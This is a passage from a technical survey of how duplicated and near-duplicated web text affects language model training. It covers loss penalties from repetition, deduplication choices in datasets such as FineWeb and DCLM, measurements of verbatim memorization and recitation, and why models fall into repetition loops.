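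The team took 1,000 educational web pages and made six altered copies of each. Three were translations into Chinese, French and German. Of the other three, one had about 5% of its characters replaced, one had about 5% of its words deleted, and one had every other letter capitalized. The team then used a range of models to measure the cosine similarity between each original's gradient and those of its copies, with pairs of unrelated English pages as a baseline.

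In weaker models, several kinds of altered copy were no closer to the original than an unrelated page was, and some were further away. These models' gradients depended mostly on surface features such as language and capitalization. In more capable models, the altered copies were consistently closer than unrelated pages. The same change appeared during training, after fewer steps in larger models. A translation may therefore be mostly new material for a small model but partly a repeat for a large one.

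Kazdan and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to estimate what this could cost. Suppose a dataset expresses *K* different meanings, and the gradients of two versions of the same meaning have a similarity of ρ. Training on *n* documents is then worth about as much as training on this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

The result cannot rise much above K/ρ, however large *n* becomes. With a million meanings, the limit is 10 million documents if ρ is 0.1 and 2 million if ρ is 0.5. So the same dataset has less variety for a model that recognizes more of the repetition.

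Larger datasets also contain more close matches. The team embedded all 192 million documents in a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour. Up to about a million documents, the average gap between neighbours shrank at the steady rate expected if the embeddings were spread randomly. Beyond 10 million, it shrank much faster. In a dataset of 44 million machine-written documents, the gap began to shrink faster than expected at about a tenth of that size.

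Sampling explains part of the acceleration. If a document has only one close match in the full collection, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of including that match, while a sample of 100 million has a better than even chance. Small samples therefore miss most of the repetition in a large dataset. The measurement also depends on the embedding model, EmbeddingGemma, which Li and colleagues also chose for CuraWeb. Given the false matches in their work, some of the near neighbours probably have different meanings.

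Kazdan and colleagues tested how a limited supply of different pages affects training. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on pages drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents, so pages from the smaller pools came up repeatedly. They compared these with models of the same sizes trained on data with almost no repeats. Even a small pool barely raised small models' loss on held-out text, but the increase grew quickly with model size. A developer who tested a dataset only on small models would therefore overestimate how well a large model trained on it would perform.

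The team could predict the penalty from the training compute and the size of the pool. Its formula for the loss was off by 0.77% on average. When the team estimated the pool size from the embeddings instead of using the true size, the error rose only to 0.90%.

Kazdan and colleagues used exact repeats as a stand-in for semantic duplicates in these training runs because they could not afford to train models large enough to recognize translations as repeats. They describe exact repeats as a worst case. Identical pages have identical gradients in any model at a given point in training, so the runs cannot show how much more harm semantic duplicates do as models get better at recognizing meaning. The larger models also trained on proportionally more text, so their training repeated each page in a pool more often. Kazdan and colleagues leave the direct test, training large models on data without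 semantic duplicates, to future work.

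## How much does repeated text harm learning?

Repetition does little harm when a developer runs out of new text and trains a model on the whole of a large dataset a few times. It can do far more harm when a small part of the data appears a hundred times. This happens when deduplication misses some copies, so that most pages appear once and a few appear very often.

Both kinds of experiment measure held-out loss, the loss on text the model did not train on, because training loss also falls when the model merely memorizes repeated passages.

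### Several passes over the whole dataset

Most early large language models made a single pass over their training data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of repeating data. They trained over 400 models on parts of C4, and in one set of comparisons they fixed the total number of training tokens and varied how many were unique. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, had a held-out loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion tokens.

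To estimate the value of further passes, the team treated each repeat of a token as worth a little less than the one before. Suppose a dataset has *U* tokens and the model makes *R* more passes after the first. The training is then worth as much as a single pass over this many new tokens:

D′ = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

The constant R\* was estimated at about 15. By this formula, four passes over a dataset are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, and 16 passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much. No number of passes can be equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

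The formula allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the loss rise again in some runs, including runs with 44 passes, but they expected better training settings to prevent this. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), they also left out most such runs when fitting the formula. That paper found the same rise in models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports it for general pretraining text and for the smaller, specialized datasets that developers use later. The models were overfitting, meaning they kept getting better at predicting their training text but got worse at predicting new text.

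Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, built overfitting into the formula. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to one billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over 50 million to six billion tokens. Their formula counts repeated tokens at full value and then adds a separate penalty to the loss. In its simplest version, for a model with *N* parameters and a constant *P*, the penalty is:

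penalty = P × R × N/U

Doubling the size of the model doubles the penalty, and so does halving the dataset. The same number of passes over the same text can therefore be harmless for a small model but harm a large one. In the best-fitting version, each pass adds more to the penalty than the one before.

The two formulas lead to opposite advice for a developer with spare compute but no new text. Muennighoff and colleagues would use most of the compute for more passes over the same text. Lovelace and colleagues would, beyond a certain point, train a larger model for fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues tested both recommendations with 500 million unique tokens and equal compute. A 950-million-parameter model trained for seven passes, following Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, reached a loss of 2.96, while a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes reached 2.88.

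Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the curve that Muennighoff and colleagues used for unrepeated data in the older analysis. That curve came from another group's experiments and explained only 71% of the variation in the Muennighoff team's own single-pass runs. A curve fitted to those runs explains 99%, and with it the older formula also favours larger models.

Developers can also reduce the penalty by raising weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's parameters towards zero at every training step, which limits overfitting. A tenfold increase cut *P* by about 70%. But it also raised the loss of models that made only one pass over the data, so it helps only when developers repeat the data many times.

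Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested repetition on a larger scale in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens from DCLM. The average score on DCLM's 22 general tests was 55.0 after one pass over the text and 48.9 after ten passes over a tenth as much text. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 52.3.

Training repeatedly on DCLM still worked better than a single pass over a dataset ten times as large. DCLM is the top tenth of this larger dataset by classifier score, so selecting better pages helped more than avoiding repetition. Fang and colleagues do not expect this to hold at every scale. If text is very scarce relative to computing power, they think a few passes over the larger dataset would probably work better than many passes over the smaller one.

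Four passes is therefore not a fixed limit. Muennighoff and colleagues' four-pass run used about five unique tokens of training text per parameter, and repetition would probably have harmed a larger model more on the same text. With more text, extra passes should do less harm. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows mathematically that the number of useful passes grows with the size of the dataset in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model.

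### A small part repeated many times

Imperfect deduplication leaves a different pattern, which Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic imitated in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of these were new and the other 10% came from a small pool of text repeated many times.

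Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times did the most harm to a model with 800 million parameters, raising its held-out loss nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters trained without repeats. Repeating a larger share of the data a few times, or a tiny share many thousands of times, did much less harm.

Repeated training text did the most harm to models' ability to copy. Researchers tested this ability by measuring the loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* pasted 11 times in a row. A model that can copy should predict the later copies well, whatever the paragraph is about. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the worst repeat count, the rise in general held-out loss was equivalent to making the model up to 15% smaller. On the copying test, some models did only as well as models with a third as many parameters.

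The team also looked for the cause inside the models. Language models copy text partly using induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. On average, the same 3% of repeats weakened this matching as much as making the model 32% smaller would.

The effect also appears in very small models with a single layer and a simpler copying mechanism. The *Harry Potter* paragraph contains the word "Potters" several times, split into the tokens "Pot" and "ters". At the last three occurrences, a model trained without repeats gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot". A model trained with 10% repeats gave it less than 4%, although the word had already appeared in the text and was available to copy.

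Further training did not fully repair the damage. The team took a model whose pretraining data was 90% repeated tokens, again at the most harmful repeat count, and trained it on computer code. The model soon forgot most of the repeated text, but it still predicted code less well than a model trained on code from the start.

### The cost in computing

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which was unusually many for their small models and few for their large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but increased the amount of text with model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. The main runs used 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computing.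 Other runs used from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter.

Repeats always took up 10% of the tokens, and the team varied only how often each repeated document appeared. The model with 344 million parameters trained on 6.9 billion tokens, of which 688 million were repeats. These could be 68.8 million tokens seen 10 times or 688,000 tokens seen 1,000 times. The fitted worst case was about 4.5 million tokens seen about 155 times. Those 4.5 million tokens make up less than 0.1% of the distinct text in the run.

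Across all the runs, the worst repeat count raised held-out loss by between 1.0% and 4.2%. That sounds small, but late in training even a small improvement in loss takes a lot of computing. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore convert the damage into compute-equivalent loss, the share of the computing that the repeats in effect wasted. The calculation has three steps:

- Fit a curve to runs without repeats that gives the loss *L* for any amount of computing *C*. Here the curve was L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317).
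- Take the loss of a run with repeats and find the amount of computing, C\*, at which the curve gives the same loss.
- The compute-equivalent loss is 1 − C\*/C, where *C* is the computing that the run actually used.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the largest model used 6 × 344 million × 6.88 billion, or 1.42 × 10^19, operations. The curve gives a loss of about 2.93 for that much computing and about 3.01 for 67% of it. With the worst pool of repeats, the model's loss was about 3.01. Training on text without repeats could have reached the same loss with two thirds of the computing, so the compute-equivalent loss is 33%.

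Only 10% of the computing went into the repeats. If they had taught the model nothing and done no harm, the loss would have been about 10%. The repeats must therefore also have made the model learn less from the other 90% of its text.

The cost was highest for the largest models:

| Parameters | Compute-equivalent loss at the worst repeat count |
|---|---|
| 34 million | 19% |
| 48 million | 19% |
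| 63 million | 21% |
| 93 million | 21% |
| 153 million | 26% |
| 344 million | 33% |

These percentages are less certain than the existence of a peak. The curve has three constants fitted to only six runs, and a small change in its lowest possible loss, 2.365, noticeably changes the percentages. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore treat them as estimates. The peaks are also broad, so 155 repeats is not much worse than somewhat fewer or more.

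### Why the damage peaks at a middle repeat count

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorizing the repeated text competes with learning to predict text in general. In their rough numbers, a model with 800 million parameters has a loss of 2.0 per token, a model half that size has a loss of 2.2, and fully memorized text has a loss of zero. Suppose the larger model can memorize the repeated tenth of its training text by giving up half its capacity. Its average training loss becomes:

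0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours the exchange, even though the model's loss on new text rises from 2.0 to 2.2.

The size of the pool of repeated text determines whether the model can memorize it and how much capacity that takes. If the pool is large and repeats only a few times, the model doesn't see it often enough to memorize it and may not have the room. If the pool is tiny, the model memorizes it early using little capacity, and further copies have little effect. A pool of intermediate size is small enough to memorize but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity. The experiments fit this account, since the damage peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero. But Hernandez and colleagues did not measure how much capacity the memorized text took up.

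Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same kind of peak in linear regression, so it does not depend on the design of language models. In their simulations, the error on new examples was highest at a middle repeat count. Their regression model includes only some of the factors that determine each answer. The missing factors act like noise, which averages out over many different examples but not over copies of one example, because every copy has the same noise. The model then fits that noise as if it were a real pattern.

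In the language models, the worst repeat count fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest. For a model with *N* parameters, the fitted trend is:

worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10^10 × N^(−0.96)

A model ten times as large therefore does worst at about a ninth as many repeats. For a model with seven billion parameters, the formula gives eight repeats. Above about 62 billion parameters, it gives fewer than one, which is impossible.

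The formula breaks down because the worst pool grows much faster than the supply of repeated tokens. The fitted pool size grows as N^1.84, while the total number of training tokens, and so the tenth set aside for repeats, grows only in proportion to *N*. For a large enough model, the pool would have to be larger than the tenth that is supposed to contain it. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore read the trend for very large models only as a sign that the capacity to memorize grows quickly. They describe it as growing faster than compute, although in their fit the worst pool grows slightly more slowly than compute, as C^0.93.

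Even the figure for seven billion parameters is for a model 20 times larger than any they trained. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier predicted, by extrapolating from their own results, that just two repeats would significantly harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They assumed only 100 billion training tokens and expected less harm in practice because developers train such models for longer. Neither experiment covers near-duplicates or semantic duplicates, which may be more or less harmful than exact copies.

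### Is it best to remove every copy?

Real duplicates on the web differ from those in these artificial pools because people and websites do not copy pages at random. Fang and colleagues tested the effect of real duplicates with the DCLM dataset, whose 3.8 trillion tokens still include many copies because its developers deduplicated it in separate parts. Fang's team selected 138 billion tokens in several ways and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each selection.

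| How the team selected pages | Average of 22 general tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Kept or dropped each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Removed all extra copies, then drew pages at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Drew pages at random from the original dataset | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Kept one copy of each page that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Keeping whole groups of copies gave by far the lowest average, with an MMLU score no better than guessing. Removing all extra copies first gave a much higher average, but still scored lower than a plain random draw. The random draw took about 3.6% of the dataset, so it rarely picked the same page twice, but it favoured pages with many copies. A page with ten copies had a 31% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 3.6% for a page with one.

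The widely copied pages in DCLM therefore seem to be better training text than the rest. The last row of the table supports this, since that selection left out more than 96% of the documents and still did well. But these pages had already passed DCLM's quality classifier. In a less filtered dataset, many of the most copied pages would be login notices and legal boilerplate.

Fang and colleagues got their best result by ranking pages on both classifier score and number of copies, then keeping one copy of each top-ranked page. This raised the general average to 46.1 and MMLU to 46.0. They had enough good text to use the copy counts only for choosing pages, without repeating any. When they instead started from 280 billion tokens, good pages were scarcer, and the best method repeated the higher-ranked pages more often.

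FineWeb's developers had run into the same problem. After deduplicating each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, Penedo and colleagues tried four lighter ways of removing the remaining copies across all crawls:

- Keeping one page per web address left 5.6 trillion tokens.
- Keeping one copy of every line left 4.4 trillion.
- Removing only repeated lines of at least ten words, and then dropping documents with fewer than three sentences, left 2.9 trillion.
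- Keeping one copy of every run of three lines left 3.7 trillion.

All four produced consistently worse models than the data deduplicated crawl by crawl. The proposed explanation is that removing copies across crawls gives more weight to pages that appear only once, many of which are junk. A useful page that stays online for ten years can turn up in dozens of crawls, while a page of random text may turn up in one. Deduplicating across crawls leaves one copy of each, so the two pages then count equally.

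For FineWeb2, which covers languages other than English, Penedo and colleagues used their heuristic filters to judge which stored copy counts went with good pages. In most of the languages they checked, the filters rejected an above-average share of both the pages with no copies and the most copied pages, and a smaller share of the pages in between. The team repeated pages up to ten times if their copy count had the lowest rejection rate, and used pages only once if the rate for their copy count was above average.

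In tests on nine languages with 1.46-billion-parameter models, this selective repetition generally improved benchmark scores, even in languages where deduplication alone had made little difference. The gain is net of any harm from the repeats, so it shows only that the benefit of seeing better pages more often was larger than that harm.

*K2-V2* uses a simpler rule that repeats pages more often if they had more copies. A page with two to five copies is repeated three times, and this rises to ten times for a page with more than 1,000. Its developers chose these numbers using judgement and small experiments. Penedo and colleagues object that the rule favours the most copied pages, which they found were generally worse. This probably had little effect on K2-V2, because pages with more than 1,000 copies made up less than 0.01% of its training mix.

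The strongest evidence for thorough deduplication comes from *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to eight billion parameters, on 23 differently processed versions of Common Crawl data. Removing exact duplicates shrank the data by only 17%, but they project that it would reduce the computing needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. They project that also removing near-duplicates, with a similarity of at least 0.7, would reduce it by another factor of ten.

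These factors are rough, and the paper puts the total saving at 300, although 100 times ten is 1,000. The projections extend fitted curves far beyond the computing used in the actual runs, where a small error in a curve can change the answer enormously. They do not directly contradict the FineWeb result, because Ardalani and colleagues compared deduplicated text with text that had not been deduplicated at all and judged the models by held-out loss, while Penedo and colleagues started from text already free of near-duplicates within each crawl and judged the models by benchmark scores.

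Ardalani and colleagues also found that the ranking of datasets changes with scale. The version that gave the lowest loss with little compute often did worse than another version when both used more. Small trial runs are therefore a limited guide to how many copies to keep, and the FineWeb2 tests used models far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2.

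## Why do models recite text that was copied many times?

Language models can recite parts of their training text word for word, and they do so far more often for passages that appear many times in it. Training on each copy raises the probabilities the model assigns to the passage's tokens, and the model recites the passage when all of those probabilities are high.

The chance of reciting a whole passage grows much faster than the probability of any one token. If a model samples each token from its predicted probabilities, its chance of producing an exact passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. For a 50-token passage in which every token has a probability of 0.8, that chance is about one in 70,000. At 0.9 it is about one in 200, and at 0.99 it is about 60%. A few more copies can therefore turn a passage the model almost never produces into one it produces often.

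### How do researchers measure memorization?

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave what is now the standard definition of memorization. A model has memorized a passage of its training data if, when prompted with the *k* tokens that come before it there, it reproduces the passage exactly while choosing the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", it has memorized the number. In most of the paper's experiments, the continuation is 50 tokens, or about 25 words.

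This test misses near-copies, because a single changed comma counts as a failure. Carlini and colleagues found passages with thousands of copies that a large model had apparently not memorized, but for many of them the model's version differed only in unimportant characters. The test also misses cases where the model recites a different training document that begins the same way. Among passages with 100 copies, 15.8% passed the test, but 32.6% of the outputs appeared somewhere in the training data.

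Other measures are looser or more sensitive:

- Lee and colleagues also count a continuation as copied if its edit similarity to the original is above 0.8, which allows for small changes.
- Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate the probability that the model produces the exact continuation when it samples at random. They count a passage as memorized if the probability is at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts.
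- Membership tests check whether the model's loss on a passage is lower than expected for text it has never seen. They can detect traces of a passage that the model would not recite.
- A survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), *Beyond the Black Box*, describes a measure that counts a passage as memorized only if a much shorter prompt can produce it.

### Copies, model size and prompt length

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on a different version of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate pages, and one without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt, and the team counted the tokens in runs of at least 50 copied exactly from the training data.

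| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate pages removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication thus cut recitation by a factor of 6 to 14. Recitation was much more common with prompts. When the team gave the first model the opening 32 tokens of a training page that had duplicates, the model closely reproduced the continuation over 40% of the time.

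In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated text from several models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character passage from the training data appeared. A passage with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If the trend is the same for any number of copies, doubling the copies makes a passage appear eight times as often.

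Kandpal and colleagues also report that deduplication cut the amount of recited training text by a factor of about 20. They tested two of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained, so their result is not an independent confirmation. They counted distinct 400-character passages instead of tokens, which may explain the larger factor.

Carlini and colleagues studied GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to six billion parameters, trained on The Pile. A random sample would have contained too few highly repeated passages, so they drew equal numbers of passages from each range of copy counts, up to about 900 copies. Each doubling of the copy count added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of passages that the models completed exactly. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points. Longer prompts also raised the share, from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with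 450 for the largest model.

Recitation rises more slowly with copy count here than in Kandpal and colleagues' experiment because the prompt supplies the start of the passage. Kandpal and colleagues counted how often a model produced a passage with no prompt, so the model had to produce the start too.

The high percentages apply to a sample full of repeated text. In a uniformly random sample, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of passages, even with a prompt of 950 tokens. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the model had memorized at least 1% of The Pile, after allowing for text that any model could guess.

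Carlini and colleagues also tested the models from Lee and colleagues' experiment. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, removing repeated passages cut the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. For passages with more than about 100 copies, deduplication did not help. They suspect that the deduplication missed some copies, because any practical method has to use a single definition of a duplicate.

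### Do altered copies count?

Searches for exact repeats miss near-duplicates. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether these altered copies still add to memorization. They generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens, inserted ten versions of each passage in a book, and continued training an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books.

The team then used a membership test to distinguish the hidden passages from similar ones that the model had not seen. The test's score is the chance that it ranks a seen passage above an unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. A single copy gave a score of 0.59, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. Changing four tokens in each of nine of the ten copies lowered the score to 0.87, and changing about a third of the tokens in each lowered it to 0.68.

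In a larger study, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) converted such scores into equivalent numbers of exact copies. They trained a model on one exact copy of each passage, then on two, and so on, and recorded the score each time. If a set of altered copies gives the same score as a smaller number of exact copies, dividing that number by the size of the set gives the value of one altered copy. The table shows results for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters.

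| Change to a 100-token passage | Value, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 20 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.34 |
| Half the tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrased by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Three other models, from Google, Microsoft and Meta, gave similar values for replaced tokens. So two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed add more to memorization than one exact copy.

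Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Replacing tokens at random destroys a passage's meaning, yet copies with 15 random tokens were still worth 0.43, more than any paraphrase. Paraphrases that kept more of the original word sequences were also worth more. Kazdan and colleagues found that capable models treat translations partly as repeats, which seems to conflict with this result. But Shilov and colleagues measured memory for exact wording, in models of one to three billion parameters, and they say the balance may differ in larger models trained from scratch.

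Altered copies are common in real datasets. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a dataset whose developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They estimated that each passage also had about 4,000 altered copies within 14 edits of the original, and more than 20,000 within 50 edits. Some came from templated pages, such as a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts.

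Deleting every exact repeat of 50 tokens or more would still leave about 2,500 altered copies within 20 edits of each passage. In the experiments, each copy that close to the original had more than 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy. If these effects add up, the remaining copies would have as much effect as 750 exact copies. Deleting repeats as short as 20 tokens would remove more of them, but probably also a lot of useful text.

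Earlier studies that counted only exact copies underestimated how many repeats were behind some of the memorization, because they missed slightly altered copies. In The Pile, almost 30% of duplicated passages have at least one other copy with up to four tokens changed, and 10% have as many of these altered copies as exact ones.

### Passages inserted on purpose

In ordinary training data, passages with many copies differ from rare ones in other ways. For instance, they may be simpler and so easier to predict. To isolate the effect of copying, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted passages from books, biographies and test questions into DCLM and randomly chose how many copies of each to add, from none to 256. They trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token dataset,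 too little to reduce the models' general performance.

The larger models memorized passages after fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the 500-billion-token dataset than in the smaller one, so memorization depends on a passage's share of the training text as well as its copy count.

The timing of the copies made a large difference. In separate runs with one-billion-parameter models, Wei and colleagues inserted all the copies during one part of training. The finished model had not memorized the copies when they came in the first quarter, but when they came in the last quarter it memorized more than when the same copies were spread over the whole run. The team therefore recommends placing sensitive text early. The result also suggests that duplicates are riskier in the selective mix many developers use after pretraining than in the main crawl, although the team did not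 test such a stage.

The results also depended on the measure. The larger model trained on 100 billion tokens had a clearly lower loss on Wikipedia passages with four copies than on passages it had not seen, but the test for exact continuation showed no difference until 16 copies.

### Recovering personal details

Some of the inserted biographies described invented people and followed a fixed template with nine details, such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. With 16 copies of a biography in the training data, the eight-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt contained most of the others. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained only the name. It also varied by type of detail, so a model may reproduce a person's occupation but not their email address, or the reverse.

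The team also inserted chats under random usernames. Given a description of someone's interests and circumstances, the larger model picked the right username from ten candidates 34% of the time when the chat was inserted 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. The description did not appear in the training data, so the model had to connect it with what the person wrote in the chat.

Models can do this kind of recall without seeing exact copies. Wei and colleagues trained further models on biographies that were worded differently each time. At high copy counts, the eight-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than the original when the prompt gave only a name. Paraphrases can make facts easier to retrieve, though Shilov and colleagues found that they add little to the recitation of exact wording. Deduplication by wording therefore does little to protect a person whose details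 appear on many differently worded pages.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) also separated recitation from knowledge. They used GPT-4o to write news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, along with questions about those events. They then trained existing Llama and Gemma models on a mix containing 5% invented text. After several passes, the models could reproduce the endings of many documents exactly.

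Models trained on structured lists of the same facts memorized the lists almost completely but improved less on the questions than models trained on the varied documents. This may be partly because there were far fewer lists, so each one was repeated more often. Training on the documents also raised scores on questions about events the models had never seen, so some of the improvement must have come from familiarity with the style of the invented material.

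### Books and news articles

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with publicly available parameters on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers have used for training. They moved through each book in steps of ten characters. At each step they gave each model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Given only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, it produced an almost perfect copy of the whole book. An average over all 200 books would have hidden these cases, and copyright law generally judges each work separately.

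Both books are very popular, so extra copies and quotations on the web are a plausible cause, but the study cannot confirm this without data on how often the books' text appeared in training. Popularity alone does not seem to be enough. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular old books equally often, their larger model memorized the popular ones only slightly better, and the smaller model showed no clear difference.

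Commercial models also recite text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four and found that two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, continued the opening of a book when simply asked, although attempts to recover longer text did not always succeed. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes similar evidence for news articles, a 127-page exhibit from the lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023. In the exhibit's examples, GPT-4 was given the opening sentences of articles and reproduced substantial parts of the rest.

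### Text that is only easy to guess

A model can pass the standard test for memorization without having memorized the passage. Carlini and colleagues checked for this by giving passages from The Pile to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, common phrases or the same few tokens repeated.

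Predictable text can reverse the usual pattern, in which more copies make memorization more likely. In T5, a family of models that learn to fill in missing words, passages with 138 to 158 copies were more likely to count as memorized than passages with 159 to 196. The first group consisted mainly of spaces and other blank characters.

Templates can also make tests of memorization inaccurate. If a model has seen the kettle shop's returns policy on 299 pages, it can probably complete the policy on the 300th without having seen that page. The model has memorized the policy, but the test would wrongly count the page as memorized too. Experiments with inserted text avoid most of this error by comparing each passage with similar ones that the researchers left out of the training data.

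Some passages that models memorize after few exposures are hard to guess. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, test questions that appeared only once in the training data were enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. But Kandpal and colleagues found that membership tests did little better than chance on generated passages that occurred only once in the training data. Their models were smaller, and the two studies used different measures. Carlini and colleagues expected larger models to memorize many passages with just a few copies, so removing duplicates lowers the risk but does not eliminate it.

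It is also hard to tell from finished models how much deduplication helped. Carlini and colleagues found that Meta's OPT models, which were trained on deduplicated text, had memorized far less of The Pile than the GPT-Neo models had. Even the OPT model with 66 billion parameters had memorized a smaller share than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. But OPT's training data only partly overlapped with The Pile, so the difference may have little to do with deduplication.

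### When is recitation useful?

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* that a model has to memorize short snippets and facts to write fluently and answer questions about the world. People may also want exact wording, such as a famous quotation or the text of a software licence. Open-source licences were among the passages that GPT-Neo models of every size had memorized.

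Lee and colleagues counted all recited text the same way, whether it was a phone number, a common phrase or a public figure's words. Much of what they saw was fairly harmless, but they did not measure how much. Their tenfold reduction in recited text therefore does not mean private or copyrighted text became ten times less likely to appear.

Deduplication also works without regard to whether a passage is sensitive or useful, so it keeps a password that someone posted once but removes most copies of a well-known speech. Lee and colleagues warn that it may also separate quotations from their sources. Credits often repeat across many pages, so a program that deletes repeated passages might remove a credit and keep the text it belongs to. The model would then learn the words without learning who wrote them.

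## Why do models fall into loops or fail on odd tokens?

Language models sometimes repeat one sentence until they reach their length limit, or answer a harmless-looking word with nonsense. Researchers have linked both failures to repetitive web text, but the causes differ. A loop develops while the model is writing, because the text it has already written makes a repeat more likely. Failures on odd tokens begin before training, when a program builds the model's vocabulary from text that may be full of spam.

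### How one repetition leads to the next

Loops are most common with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and gave it the start of a passage about a lunar crater. The model soon wrote that the South Crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then kept repeating that sentence. People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row, and the rate of such repeats in the Wikipedia text is 0.02%.

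Xu and colleagues then measured how an earlier occurrence of a sentence changes the model's predictions. After "I love oranges. I love", the model gives "oranges" a higher probability than after "I love" alone, because the text already contains an example of what comes next. They tested this on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. On the second occurrence, the model gave more than 90% of the tokens a higher probability than on the first. The average token probability kept rising with further repeats until it levelled off.

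If a sentence's probability was high to begin with, it rose faster and reached a higher level. Greedy decoding produces high-probability sentences, which helps explain why it loops so easily.

Random sampling can break the loop, but this becomes less likely as the probability of repeating each token rises. As with recitation, small changes per token compound over a whole sentence. If the model repeats each token of a 20-token sentence with a probability of 0.9, it completes another copy 12% of the time. At 0.999, it does so 98% of the time and produces about 50 more copies on average.

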